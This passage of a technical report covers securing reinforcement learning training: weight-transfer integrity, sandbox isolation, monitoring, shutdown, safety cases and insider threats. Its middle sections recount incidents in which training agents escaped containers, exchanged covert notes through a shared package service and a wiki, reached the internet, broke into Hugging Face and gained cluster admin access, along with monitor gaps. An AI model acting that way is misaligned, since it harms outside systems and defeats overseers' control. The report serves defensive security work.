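Badly corrupted weights usually produce poor answers, and the fingerprints used to check rollouts can expose a substituted model. A rollback, in which a worker receives old weights labeled as newer ones, is much harder to detect from the rollouts if it goes back only one or two versions. The tests of UniMatch showed that the ordinary numerical gap between worker and learner can be nearly as large as the change from one update. The false label also lets the rollouts bypass the staleness limit, because the learner treats them as coming from a newer policy.

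The wrong version of the weights is easier to detect on delivery, because correct copies are bit-for-bit identical. A hash comparison therefore needs no allowance for numerical noise.

### Why small updates need a check on the whole model

A worker can apply an intact update and still end up with the wrong model. Suppose a model has three weights. Version 6 is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), version 7 changes the third weight to 0.90, and version 8 changes the second to 0.21. A worker that missed version 7 and applied the update for version 8 would have (0.50, 0.21, 0.80) instead of the correct (0.50, 0.21, 0.90). Checking the update's hash would not catch the error, because the update was intact.

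AREAL-DTE guards against this mistake by checking that each update follows the version the worker already has. Its manifest, a file that lists the parts of an update, also records their lengths and checksums (short values for detecting changes). These checks depend on the worker's version label being correct. If someone has altered the worker's weights without changing the label, the next update will still appear to fit.

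Such an error can last a long time because a sparse update leaves most values alone, whereas a full copy would overwrite it at the next update. If each value had an independent 1 percent chance of changing at each step, a wrong value would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving 50 updates. Real changes are less random, and large weights change especially rarely.

The sender can also miss a change. To save memory, AREAL-DTE doesn't keep the previous weights. It calculates them by running the last optimizer update backwards, then compares the result with the current weights. Peng and colleagues note that rounding can prevent an exact reconstruction. If the reconstructed old value rounded to the new one, the sender would omit a weight that had changed. The payload's checksums would still match, so only a comparison of the complete models would reveal the omission.

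PULSESync includes this comparison by sending, with each update, a hash of the full model that the worker should have afterwards. The worker applies the update, hashes its own weights and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it downloads the most recent full copy, which the learner publishes every 50 updates, and all the updates since then. Recovery with nine updates to replay took 315 seconds, so a worker that often fails the check will spend much of its time recovering.

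PULSESync also sends new values instead of the differences between old and new ones. Overwriting the old values avoids the rounding errors that adding many differences can introduce.

HiLo is more complicated because its workers calculate the new weights themselves. They have to apply every gradient exactly once and in the right order, starting from the same weights and optimizer state as the learner. Getting bit-identical weights also requires matching numerical software. An honest worker with a slightly different kernel could fail a hash check, so the operator has to make the workers' calculations reproducible before a hash of the result is useful.

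### When the hash matches

If the hash of a worker's weights matches the expected hash, the worker's copy is identical to the one that someone hashed. For these to be the right weights, the hash must also have come from the learner and belong to the current version, and the learner must have produced a sound model.

In SHARDCAST, each worker hashes the assembled model and compares the result with a reference hash from the learner. If they differ, the worker discards the copy and tries the next version. However, the reference hash travels through the same relays as the weights, so someone who controlled a relay might be able to replace both. The check is enough to catch transmission errors if the relays are trustworthy, as Prime Intellect assumed, but it would be weak protection against a hostile relay.

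A trustworthy hash must also be tied to a particular version. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes an accidental example from Pythia, a public series of models with checkpoints from many stages of training. In one widely copied release, files with different checkpoint labels contained identical weights. Checking each file against its own hash would not have revealed the problem, because none of the files had changed since being hashed. The researchers found it by requiring every checkpoint to have a different hash.

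The same comparison would help in a reinforcement learning run. If versions 212 and 213 have the same hash, either the update changed no rounded values, which should be rare, or someone has mislabelled a file. Comparing hashes would not stop a deliberate rollback, though, if the worker had no trusted record linking each hash to its version.

Even when a worker's weights match the correct hash for the correct version, the hash doesn't show how the learner produced them. A model trained on false rewards would still pass the check. The hash also excludes any part of the model that wasn't used to compute it. In *FlashNext-RL*, each worker keeps its own copy of a 95-gigabyte lookup table that the learner never sends. The table affects what the model generates, but a hash of the transferred weights would leave it out.

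**Hashing time.** In the PULSESync tests, hashing a 14-gigabyte model took 0.8 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need almost a minute to hash Beam's terabyte of weights, nearly five times as long as Beam's entire update. Eight machines splitting the work equally would need about seven seconds. Hashing is therefore practical for large models if machines share the work, but it could still take longer than the fastest direct transfers.

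The learner and workers also have to hash the weights in the same format. *fabric-lib* converts 16-bit weights to 8-bit ones during the transfer, so a hash of the learner's original copy would never match a hash of the worker's copy. The learner can hash the converted weights instead. PULSESync hashes the 16-bit values in a fixed order so that different hardware produces the same hash.

### Signatures and version numbers

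A digital signature from the learner lets workers detect a replaced hash, provided they obtain the learner's public key separately. Someone who controls only a relay or storage service can't sign the replacement.

A signature on the hash alone doesn't prevent rollback, because version 190's signature is still valid. The signature must also cover the version number, and preferably the name of the run. The worker can then refuse any version older than the one it has.

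Workers that refuse older versions can still fall behind if a storage service stops offering new ones. They would keep using old weights with valid signatures and accurate labels. To notice, they need to learn the current version from a separate trusted source. In INTELLECT-2, one possible source was the service that told workers which training step needed rollouts. That service was separate from the relays, so a worker could compare that step with the version of its weights.

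| Check | Corrupted | Substituted | Old presented as new | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside the weights | Detects | Fails if the attacker can replace both | Fails | Fails |
| Signed hash | Detects | Detects unless the attacker can sign | Fails | Fails |
| Signed hash and version, with the current version from a trusted source | Detects | Detects unless the attacker can sign | Detects | Fails |

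The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) provides a common format for signatures on models. The format lists every file in a model with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The list can include the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights with an altered configuration.

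When OMS was released in June 2025, it had no standard fields for the model version, training data or hardware, though these were planned. A developer could still protect a version number by writing it in one of the signed files, but the worker's software would have to know where to look for it.

*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in models with separate memory components, describes a manifest that does include the version. It lists a hash for every part of an approved version, and the checking software rejects missing, extra or altered parts. For memory that developers distribute separately, it also records which model version the memory belongs to. A manifest like this could cover the lookup table in *FlashNext-RL*. In a test on a production checkpoint, the software identified exactly the six sets of weights that the attack had changed. It can't detect weights that were malicious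 when the developer signed them, or changes made after the check.

### Signed build records

A signature ties a model to a key, but a build record also describes how the model was made. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes two kinds of claims that a signer vouches for. An integrity claim links a model to a hash, and a provenance claim states that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs.

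Software developers have a framework for such records called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and a model's hash can tie the model to its record. For version 213, a useful record would name the training code and contain hashes of version 212, the optimizer state and the batch of rollouts. If a worker supplied poisoned samples, investigators could search these records for every version trained on them. They could also replay a suspicious update from the recorded inputs.

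If the learner writes and signs its own records, an intruder who controls the learner can sign false ones. A separate service could instead sign each record only after checking that the batch came from the rollout buffer and that the software matched an approved version. The intruder would then have to compromise both the learner and the signing service to hide tampering.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and checking the signature immediately before loading it. If a developer signs only at publication, an insider could change the model between training and publication, and the altered version would receive a valid signature. In a reinforcement learning run, the learner should therefore sign the weights before sending them to a relay or storage server.

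### Signing in practice

The clearest reports of model signing concern finished models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue. Users have to check the signatures themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's NIM software automatically checks only the checksums of downloaded files, which protects against damaged downloads but doesn't prove that NVIDIA published the model.

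In PULSESync, the learner signs a manifest for each checkpoint during training so that storage providers cannot alter the files unnoticed. The grail network used PULSESync to train 7-billion-parameter models with anonymous volunteers, and every transfer passed its checksum check. These runs are good evidence that frequent checks are practical at that scale, but they did not test the system against someone trying to substitute weights.

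OMS signatures and SLSA records do not appear in the published accounts of live frontier runs. Closed laboratories may use something similar privately, or they may consider their internal networks sufficient protection, although the earlier attacks on Ray clusters make that a poor reason to omit signatures. Signing a short list of hashes adds little work once the machines have calculated them.

### Machines that join during a run

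Signatures let a worker check who sent the weights. The sender also has to check who is asking for them, which gets harder when failed machines need quick replacements.

*RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a system that restarts only the failed part of a run. If a learner machine fails, the rollout workers keep generating. On a cluster of 256 GPUs, with a learner failure injected in every tenth of the run, RobustRL spent over 80 percent of the time on productive work. ByteRobust, which restarts the whole job, spent 60 percent. RobustRL also finished 8.4 to 17.4 percent sooner.

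The failure rate was deliberately extreme. From a rate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs at Meta, Chen and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size would normally fail about once every 117 hours. They found little benefit when failures were rare. But larger runs fail more often. At the same rate per GPU, a run of Reflection's size would have about eight failures a day, and each might bring in a replacement machine.

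RobustRL makes replacement fast by letting machines connect at any time. The usual communication software for GPUs fixes the list of members before a transfer begins, so a new machine can't simply join. In RobustRL, a recovered worker can copy the latest weights from any worker that already has them. Transferring a model with 235 billion parameters (470 gigabytes) took about 6 seconds.

Flexible membership creates a security problem because any up-to-date worker may have to decide whether to send the policy to a new worker. RobustRL's recovery checks establish whether a machine is working, but a working machine could still belong to an intruder. A new worker is also especially vulnerable to rollback because it has no earlier version number to compare with, so it could accept an old model from a compromised worker.

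The control plane could authenticate each new machine and give it a signed permit that expires quickly. The permit would list the machine, the run, the current weight version and that version's hash. A worker would send weights only to a machine with a valid permit, and the new machine could check the weights it received against the hash. Attestation could add evidence about the new machine's software.

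INTELLECT-2 used part of this approach. Its central service sent each new machine a signed invitation tied to its address and to one pool of workers, and the relays accepted connections only from known, active workers. Volunteers could still join and leave during the run. The invitation identified the machine but didn't show whether its owner was honest. That was acceptable for a model Prime Intellect intended to release, but a laboratory with secret weights would need stricter admission rules.

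An identity check that takes a few seconds would not slow recovery much. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, a replacement worker took 119 seconds to start, including 10 seconds to get the weights.

The conflict between speed and security is greater when a learner machine fails. RobustRL can stop a rollout worker and use its machine in the learner, which is quick because the software is already installed. But the worker has spent the run processing text from sandboxes and may have been compromised. After the switch, it helps calculate weights that every other worker will load. Reinstalling its software from a trusted source would reduce the risk but lose some of the time RobustRL saves. It is safer to give the learner a few spare machines that never generate rollouts, though they would sit idle until needed.

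### Theft through a legitimate worker

A rollout worker needs the weights to generate text, so authentication can't keep them from an authorized worker. Encrypting the weights during transfer can't either, because the worker has to decrypt them before using them. An intruder who takes over the worker, or a dishonest owner, can then copy the weights.

Large runs create many such copies, and a thief would need to steal only one. In the RobustRL tests, each rollout machine had eight GPUs and held a complete model. If Beam needed two machines of that size for each copy, Reflection's 8,576 rollout GPUs would have held 536 copies.

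The delivery method affects what a thief could take. A worker that receives 8-bit weights has a less precise copy than the learner's, but it still runs well enough to generate training data. HiLo's workers also hold the adapter's optimizer state, which would make it easier to continue training from a stolen copy. Removing a worker from the run stops it from receiving later versions but doesn't erase the version it already has.

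Operators can reduce the opportunities for theft by limiting where workers can send data. A rollout worker must reach the learner, the rollout buffer and the services that run its tools, but it rarely needs open internet access. Blocking other outgoing connections, as OpenAI described doing in 2024, makes it harder to copy a large model out. This protects much less on rented hardware, where the supplier controls the network and may be able to read the machine's memory. When the weights are secret, choosing which machines can be rollout workers is therefore as important as checking what the learner sends them.

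## Isolating the code that the model runs

A policy that is learning to repair software has to open files, change them and run tests, so the training system gives each rollout a computer to work on. The computers in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, according to the technical report the company published after the Hugging Face incident.

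Nobody reviews an agent's commands before they execute, because a large training run has too many rollouts in progress to supervise. The next command might be a harmless test, a faulty program that fills the disk, or an attempt to find the answer outside the task, so the sandbox has to limit the damage that any command can do.

### What a sandbox has to separate

Code in a sandbox should have no way to reach the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. One host usually runs many sandboxes, so a program that takes over the host can read and alter all of them, including the test results they return to the rollout workers.

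Sandboxes also have to isolate tasks from each other, as well as separate attempts at the same task. If one agent can leave a solution where another finds it, the second agent earns a reward for copying, and the training update reinforces that behavior.

The developer also has to isolate every sandbox from the internet and the control plane. An agent with internet access can look up answers, attack outsiders or send data out of the cluster. Access to the control plane is worse, because an agent can use the credentials there to reach the rest of the run.

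### Containers and virtual machines

Programs get memory, files and network access by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container is a group of programs that the kernel isolates from the rest. These programs can access only their own files and network connections, but every container on the host uses the same kernel. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any one of them may let a program escape its container and access the host.

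A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Code that takes over that kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. According to The Stack, a technology news site, code can still escape through the interface to the hypervisor (the program that divides a real machine into virtual ones), the software that manages each virtual machine, or the simulated storage and network devices. Escaping this way requires a much harder chain of exploits.

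A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. gVisor, which OpenAI used for some higher-risk tasks in 2024, is a compromise that keeps the container but handles most of the programs' requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

Virtual machines take extra time and memory because each one has to start a kernel. In Alibaba's test on 32 GPUs, starting sandboxes took 15 percent of an average training step. If stronger isolation doubled that time and nothing else ran during startup, each step would take about 15 percent longer. The Stack still passes on advice to put secure sandboxes ahead of performance.

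A virtual machine does not control network traffic, though, or protect against a badly designed service that every sandbox can use.

### One package service for many sandboxes

Before July 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes were containers, and the company controlled their network access separately. Some tasks had no internet access, but agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI hosted a package service that downloaded it from public sources for them. Many workloads used the same credential to log in to the service.

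In May, agents in training runs for internal research models began leaving notes for one another in the package service. Their shared credential let them write files that other agents could read, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw to do this. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using the package service to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' traffic made the service unavailable. OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline, replaced it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

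Agents regained internet access the next day. Over the following week, agents in those evaluations broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from one of the package service's containers to the host machine. They then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says its agents' actions against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

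Each sandbox had its own boundary, but the package service could store data and reach the internet, so it connected agents to one another and to the outside world. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out only through the package service.

The later technical report only partly supports The Stack's conclusion, based on OpenAI's early disclosures, that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. Two agents had broken out of their sandboxes into the surrounding virtual machine before they used the package service. But stronger sandboxes alone would not have stopped agents from exchanging notes in May, because they used the service from inside their sandboxes.

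If all agents share one credential, the service can't tell them apart, and the operator can't block one without blocking the rest. A separate read-only credential for each rollout would probably have prevented the first message board, but not the one in July, which OpenAI says an agent built through requests that required no login.

Agents could also have used the service to change what other sandboxes ran. In July, agents replaced a trusted container image (the file a container starts from) in the service's cache with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If training sandboxes had started from it, an agent's code would have run inside other rollouts and could have falsified their tool output.

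### A training run that was slow to stop

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced tighter controls, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a search task and that its web traffic should have gone to an offline copy of the web. A gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, let the agent contact a public chatbot service.

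Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an AI-written news article, quotes OpenAI's incident report on what followed. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports this failure. A later review found that the monitoring had missed other attempts to use the same gap.

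A delay in stopping a run does more harm in training than in an evaluation, because the learner may train on the rollouts in the meantime. At the speed of Alibaba's 32-GPU test, a run would complete about 25 updates in two and a half hours. If outside help raised an agent's score, those updates could make the policy more likely to seek such help again. According to Forkast, OpenAI decided to start new training runs to remove the model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

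OpenAI also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the pause in the company's top training work lasted 11 days, until October 1.

*Let It Flow*, an earlier technical report from Alibaba on an agent model named ROME, describes a similar problem. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, and their times matched rollouts in which the agent was running code. They found from the logs that the agent itself had started the activity, although no task called for it.

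The ROME account is brief, so it is better evidence that agents can exceed their permitted bounds during training than of how often they do. The cloud service's firewall raised the alarm, which also shows the value of a control outside the training system.

### Rebuilding the boundaries

OpenAI began to rebuild its research sandboxes in July and changed them again after the September incident.

| Boundary | What failed in 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
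|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and host | Agents broke out of containers | Required microVMs for its research sandboxes |
| One task and another | Agents exchanged notes through the package service | Removed the service from the sandbox environment |
| Sandbox and internet | The package service, and later a DNS gap, gave agents a way out | Added two independent blocking layers and an offline copy of the web |
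| Sandbox and control plane | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster | Rebuilt the cluster and reduced standing privileges |

OpenAI introduced the microVM requirement on July 20 and at first also blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. In August, it extended the stronger isolation to software that could be compromised while processing model output (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A grader that extracts an answer from the policy's text fits that description, even if it never runs the policy's code.

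Removing the package service eliminated both a route to the internet and a place to leave notes. Developers can instead install the software for each task before the rollout starts. This requires more preparation and suits tasks with predictable needs better than open-ended ones. If agents need a shared service, developers can at least make it read-only and give it no outside connection of its own.

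After the September incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent network layers. According to Forkast, either one would have kept the agent off the internet. If each layer had a gap on one day in 100 and the gaps were unrelated, both would be open on only one day in 10,000. But if both layers take their settings from the same file, one mistake there can open both, and the second layer adds almost no protection.

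A configuration mistake can let a model attack real systems even if the model isn't determined to escape. In August, OpenAI described a test run by Irregular, an outside security company, in an environment that was supposed to be closed but was accidentally connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real one. A second, separately configured layer of isolation could have blocked the connection.

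In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a wider change. According to Constantin, the company no longer gives its most advanced models live web access during any training, and they now search and browse a stored copy of the web instead.

Despite its name, OpenAI's earlier system, WebCache, could fetch live content under central controls, and in May some agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face. A stored copy with no outside connection cannot pass on such a request. But the agent in the September incident was supposed to be using an offline copy, so the copy protects a run only if the network blocks every other route.

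An offline copy also helps with training. The developer can remove pages that contain the answers to tasks, and investigators who replay a rollout can give the policy the same pages it saw the first time. The main drawback is that the pages go out of date, so the policy gets less practice with current information. It also gets less practice with interactive sites.

Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security experts think developers may need to go further and test frontier models in fully isolated environments. OpenAI does not yet do this. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible because tests still need some outside connections to run, and staff need them to monitor the tests. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9.

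OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment. The models found flaws in several of its defences, which the company addressed, but they found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors.

### Monitoring and shutdown

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

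Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of problems such as unauthorized access or data theft.

Reserving the most compute-intensive checks for suspicious cases reduces the overhead, but in August OpenAI estimated that monitoring still used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covered. At that rate, monitoring a run with Reflection's 8,576 rollout GPUs would take the equivalent of about 1,700 more. The overhead varies widely between workloads, so a run with simple tasks might need much less.

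OpenAI says that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the company had already improved those monitors to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the result is weak evidence about how they would handle a new kind of incident. The September run was a fairer test, and there monitoring caught one agent quickly but missed other attempts to use the same gap.

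Detection helps only if someone or something then stops the run. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. Up to an hour could pass before anyone stopped the agent. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access in several clusters.

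In November, OpenAI described a faster process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on its safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

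The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system gives the command to stop. In the September incident, the automatic stop failed and caused a longer delay, so the operator also needs to know how reliably the command arrives. Regular drills on live runs could measure that. The operator could also build a second way to stop the run that doesn't depend on the training software, such as cutting the sandboxes' network connections.

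Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. After a breach, staff have to clear or rebuild every service the agents could write to. They should also keep the affected rollouts out of the buffer, since those rollouts may have earned high rewards.

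### Safety cases before training

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

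A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a finished system. OpenAI would apply the method earlier, while the policy is still changing. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

The argument for a sandbox might start with the claim that no agent in the run can do serious harm outside the sandbox. Supporting claims would be that the agent can't reach the internet, that monitoring will detect it if it does, and that staff can then stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as attempts to break through the network controls, planted test cases for the monitors, and shutdown drills.

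OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that failed in September. According to IANS, the company said the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect successful attempts. The first assumption was false. The second held for the agent that monitoring flagged, but it is in doubt because monitoring missed other attempts. Because the assumptions were written down, it was clear which ones to re-examine before training resumed.

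Training also makes a safety case go out of date. A test may show that the policy can't escape at version 100, but version 1,000 may be more capable and may have been rewarded for probing. A useful case would therefore state how much the policy can change before staff must repeat the tests. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that new behaviour at each level of capability will make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

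### A failure of security or of alignment

OpenAI describes the July incident as a failure of both alignment and security. On the alignment side, it found that cheating had earned rewards in training. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, which OpenAI attributes to their training to work in teams. On the security side, the agents could exploit a shared service, and the evaluation lacked the monitoring and other safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere.

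There is good evidence that the models' own tendencies mattered. In July, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, whereas a newer one often kept trying. Some agents read the message board, recognized that the others were attacking real systems, and refused to take part. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software of its public products.

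A reduction of that size still leaves many attempts in a large run. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 looks for a way out of its sandbox. A run with 100 million rollouts, roughly the size of Reflection's, would include 10,000 attempts. A hundredfold reduction would leave 100, and if agents can leave notes for one another, one success is enough for all of them. Better alignment reduces the number of attempts, but at this scale the sandbox's security can't depend on it.

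TechRadar objects to calling the agents "rogue". It argues that they did what their designers built them to do, since OpenAI had pushed them to solve a difficult test and they looked for a way to cheat. This argument fits the evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour, but it doesn't account for the agents that refused. It also strengthens the case for fixing rewards and tasks, because a policy that has learned from its rewards to break through boundaries will keep testing new ones.

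Other critics doubt that the repairs go far enough. Forkast argues that each of OpenAI's fixes addresses the route that agents used last time. That fairly describes closing a DNS gap, and the September breach did follow the July and August improvements. The criticism is less fair to the removal of the package service or the ban on live web access, which block whole classes of routes.

### Gaps in the public record

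Critics also say that OpenAI has not disclosed enough. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents used an external German wiki to exchange messages and store information. They were doing this by June 19, several weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. None of the 16 events in the timeline OpenAI published in August concerns the wiki.

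TechRadar criticized OpenAI for withholding news of the wiki incident for weeks. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or use, and said that it would change its approach. The lack of a standard explains how the omission could happen, but an earlier warning would still have helped other developers and the owners of affected websites.

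Agents that can all write to the same public website, such as the wiki, are not isolated from each other, even if their cluster has no shared services. Blocking access to the live internet therefore protects the separation between tasks as well as the outside world.

Accounts of the July incident differ on how many services the agents compromised. Alspach reports four in total, while Fortune (2026) counts four in addition to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation. That review could explain why the warnings in May and June did not stop the runs. According to Forkast, the research company Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. The finding remains unconfirmed, and OpenAI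 did not respond to requests for comment on it.

### What isolation costs research

OpenAI says that meeting its new security requirements has caused great cost and delay to frontier research. In the summer, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, an upcoming model, were also paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments, and it was giving priority to safety and alignment work. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, although smaller runs and evaluations continued. In the autumn, it stopped its top training work for another 11 days.

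These are one company's figures, and they include the cost of rebuilding an environment already in use. A developer who starts with virtual machines, separate credentials and no live internet would avoid much of the disruption, but would still have slower sandbox starts and would need to continually run monitoring and maintain an offline web.

Isolation can also unintentionally make a task impossible. On May 8, an agent in an OpenAI training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on several online documents, but its sandbox had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get out of the sandbox through the package service.

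The July evaluation shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It had 898 tasks, of which 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer who cuts off the internet therefore has to check every task that relied on it, repair or remove those that can no longer be solved, and reward the policy for reporting any unsolvable tasks that the check missed.

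## Insiders with legitimate access

Sandboxes and network controls limit what untrusted code can reach, but the people who configure them could also weaken them on purpose. An insider is someone who deliberately misuses legitimate access. This excludes an engineer who ruins a run by mistake and an intruder with a stolen password, although intruders and insiders look alike in a log and many of the same controls slow both down.

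An insider can do harm through theft, sabotage or covert steering. Theft copies something secret, such as the weights, without changing the run. Sabotage makes the run fail, wastes its computing power or produces a weaker model. Colleagues usually notice the poor results, though they may blame a bug. Covert steering changes how the finished model behaves in certain situations while it still scores well on tests, so the results don't prompt an investigation. Controls against theft, such as limits on outgoing traffic, often do little to prevent sabotage or covert steering.

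### What each role can change

Job titles and permissions differ between companies, but the work itself requires roughly this division:

| Role | What the role can usually change | What usually lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Tasks, graders, training code and settings for the team's own runs | Other teams' runs, machine credentials, the release of a model |
| Infrastructure engineer | Machine images, job scheduling, permissions, storage and often the logs | The choice of tasks and rewards |
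| Data contractor | The labels, tasks and reference answers that the contractor writes | Weights, training code and the cluster |
| Cloud operator | Physical machines, networks and storage | Data encrypted with keys that only the customer holds |

An infrastructure engineer has no reason to edit rewards but may have the permissions to do so and control the log that would record the edit. A researcher can alter rewards as part of the job, so a harmful change may look like ordinary research.

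A contractor's influence depends on the share of the data they supply. Someone who wrote 1 percent of the labels would have supplied far too few to corrupt the policy in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but enough to meet the thresholds in some later studies.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, after posts about the case spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and says it dismissed him in August (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

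According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), ByteDance said that online posts had seriously exaggerated the damage by claiming that the interference involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over ten million dollars. The company said that the intern had disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but had not affected official projects or other business.

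ByteDance at first left the matter to the university of Tian Keyu, the intern it had fired. In November 2024, it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. People at ByteDance said in 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) that the company sued because he repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling that Bloomberg reviewed and 凤凰网 described. The payment is about 6 percent of the damages ByteDance sought. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

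The former intern now admits that he interfered with colleagues' experiments. In a podcast released on October 12, 2026, he denied competing for computing power and said he had objected to how another intern treated people. He described stopping programs by hand on particular occasions. A document from people who were involved gives a very different account, describing four months of disruption to a research project on about 100 GPUs and to a strategically important video-generation project. It also alleges that a model he deployed for internal testing was not the one his own project claimed to have trained. 凤凰网 found that the work histories of three people who signed the document fit it. This makes the document more credible but doesn't settle which account is right.

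A provenance record could help resolve a dispute about which model was deployed, because investigators could compare hashes of the deployed weights with hashes from the training run. No such record is public in this case.

Both accounts describe the interference as sabotage, with no suggestion that anyone gave a model a hidden preference. The projects also involved image and video generation, not reinforcement learning of language models. The case is still good evidence that a junior employee on a shared cluster can disrupt other people's training for weeks or months. The boundary between colleagues' jobs failed, and a firewall around the cluster does not protect that boundary.

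### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not covered |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not covered |
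| 3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Covered |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Covered, with occasional integrity tests of staff |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Covered, with supervised physical access for everyone |

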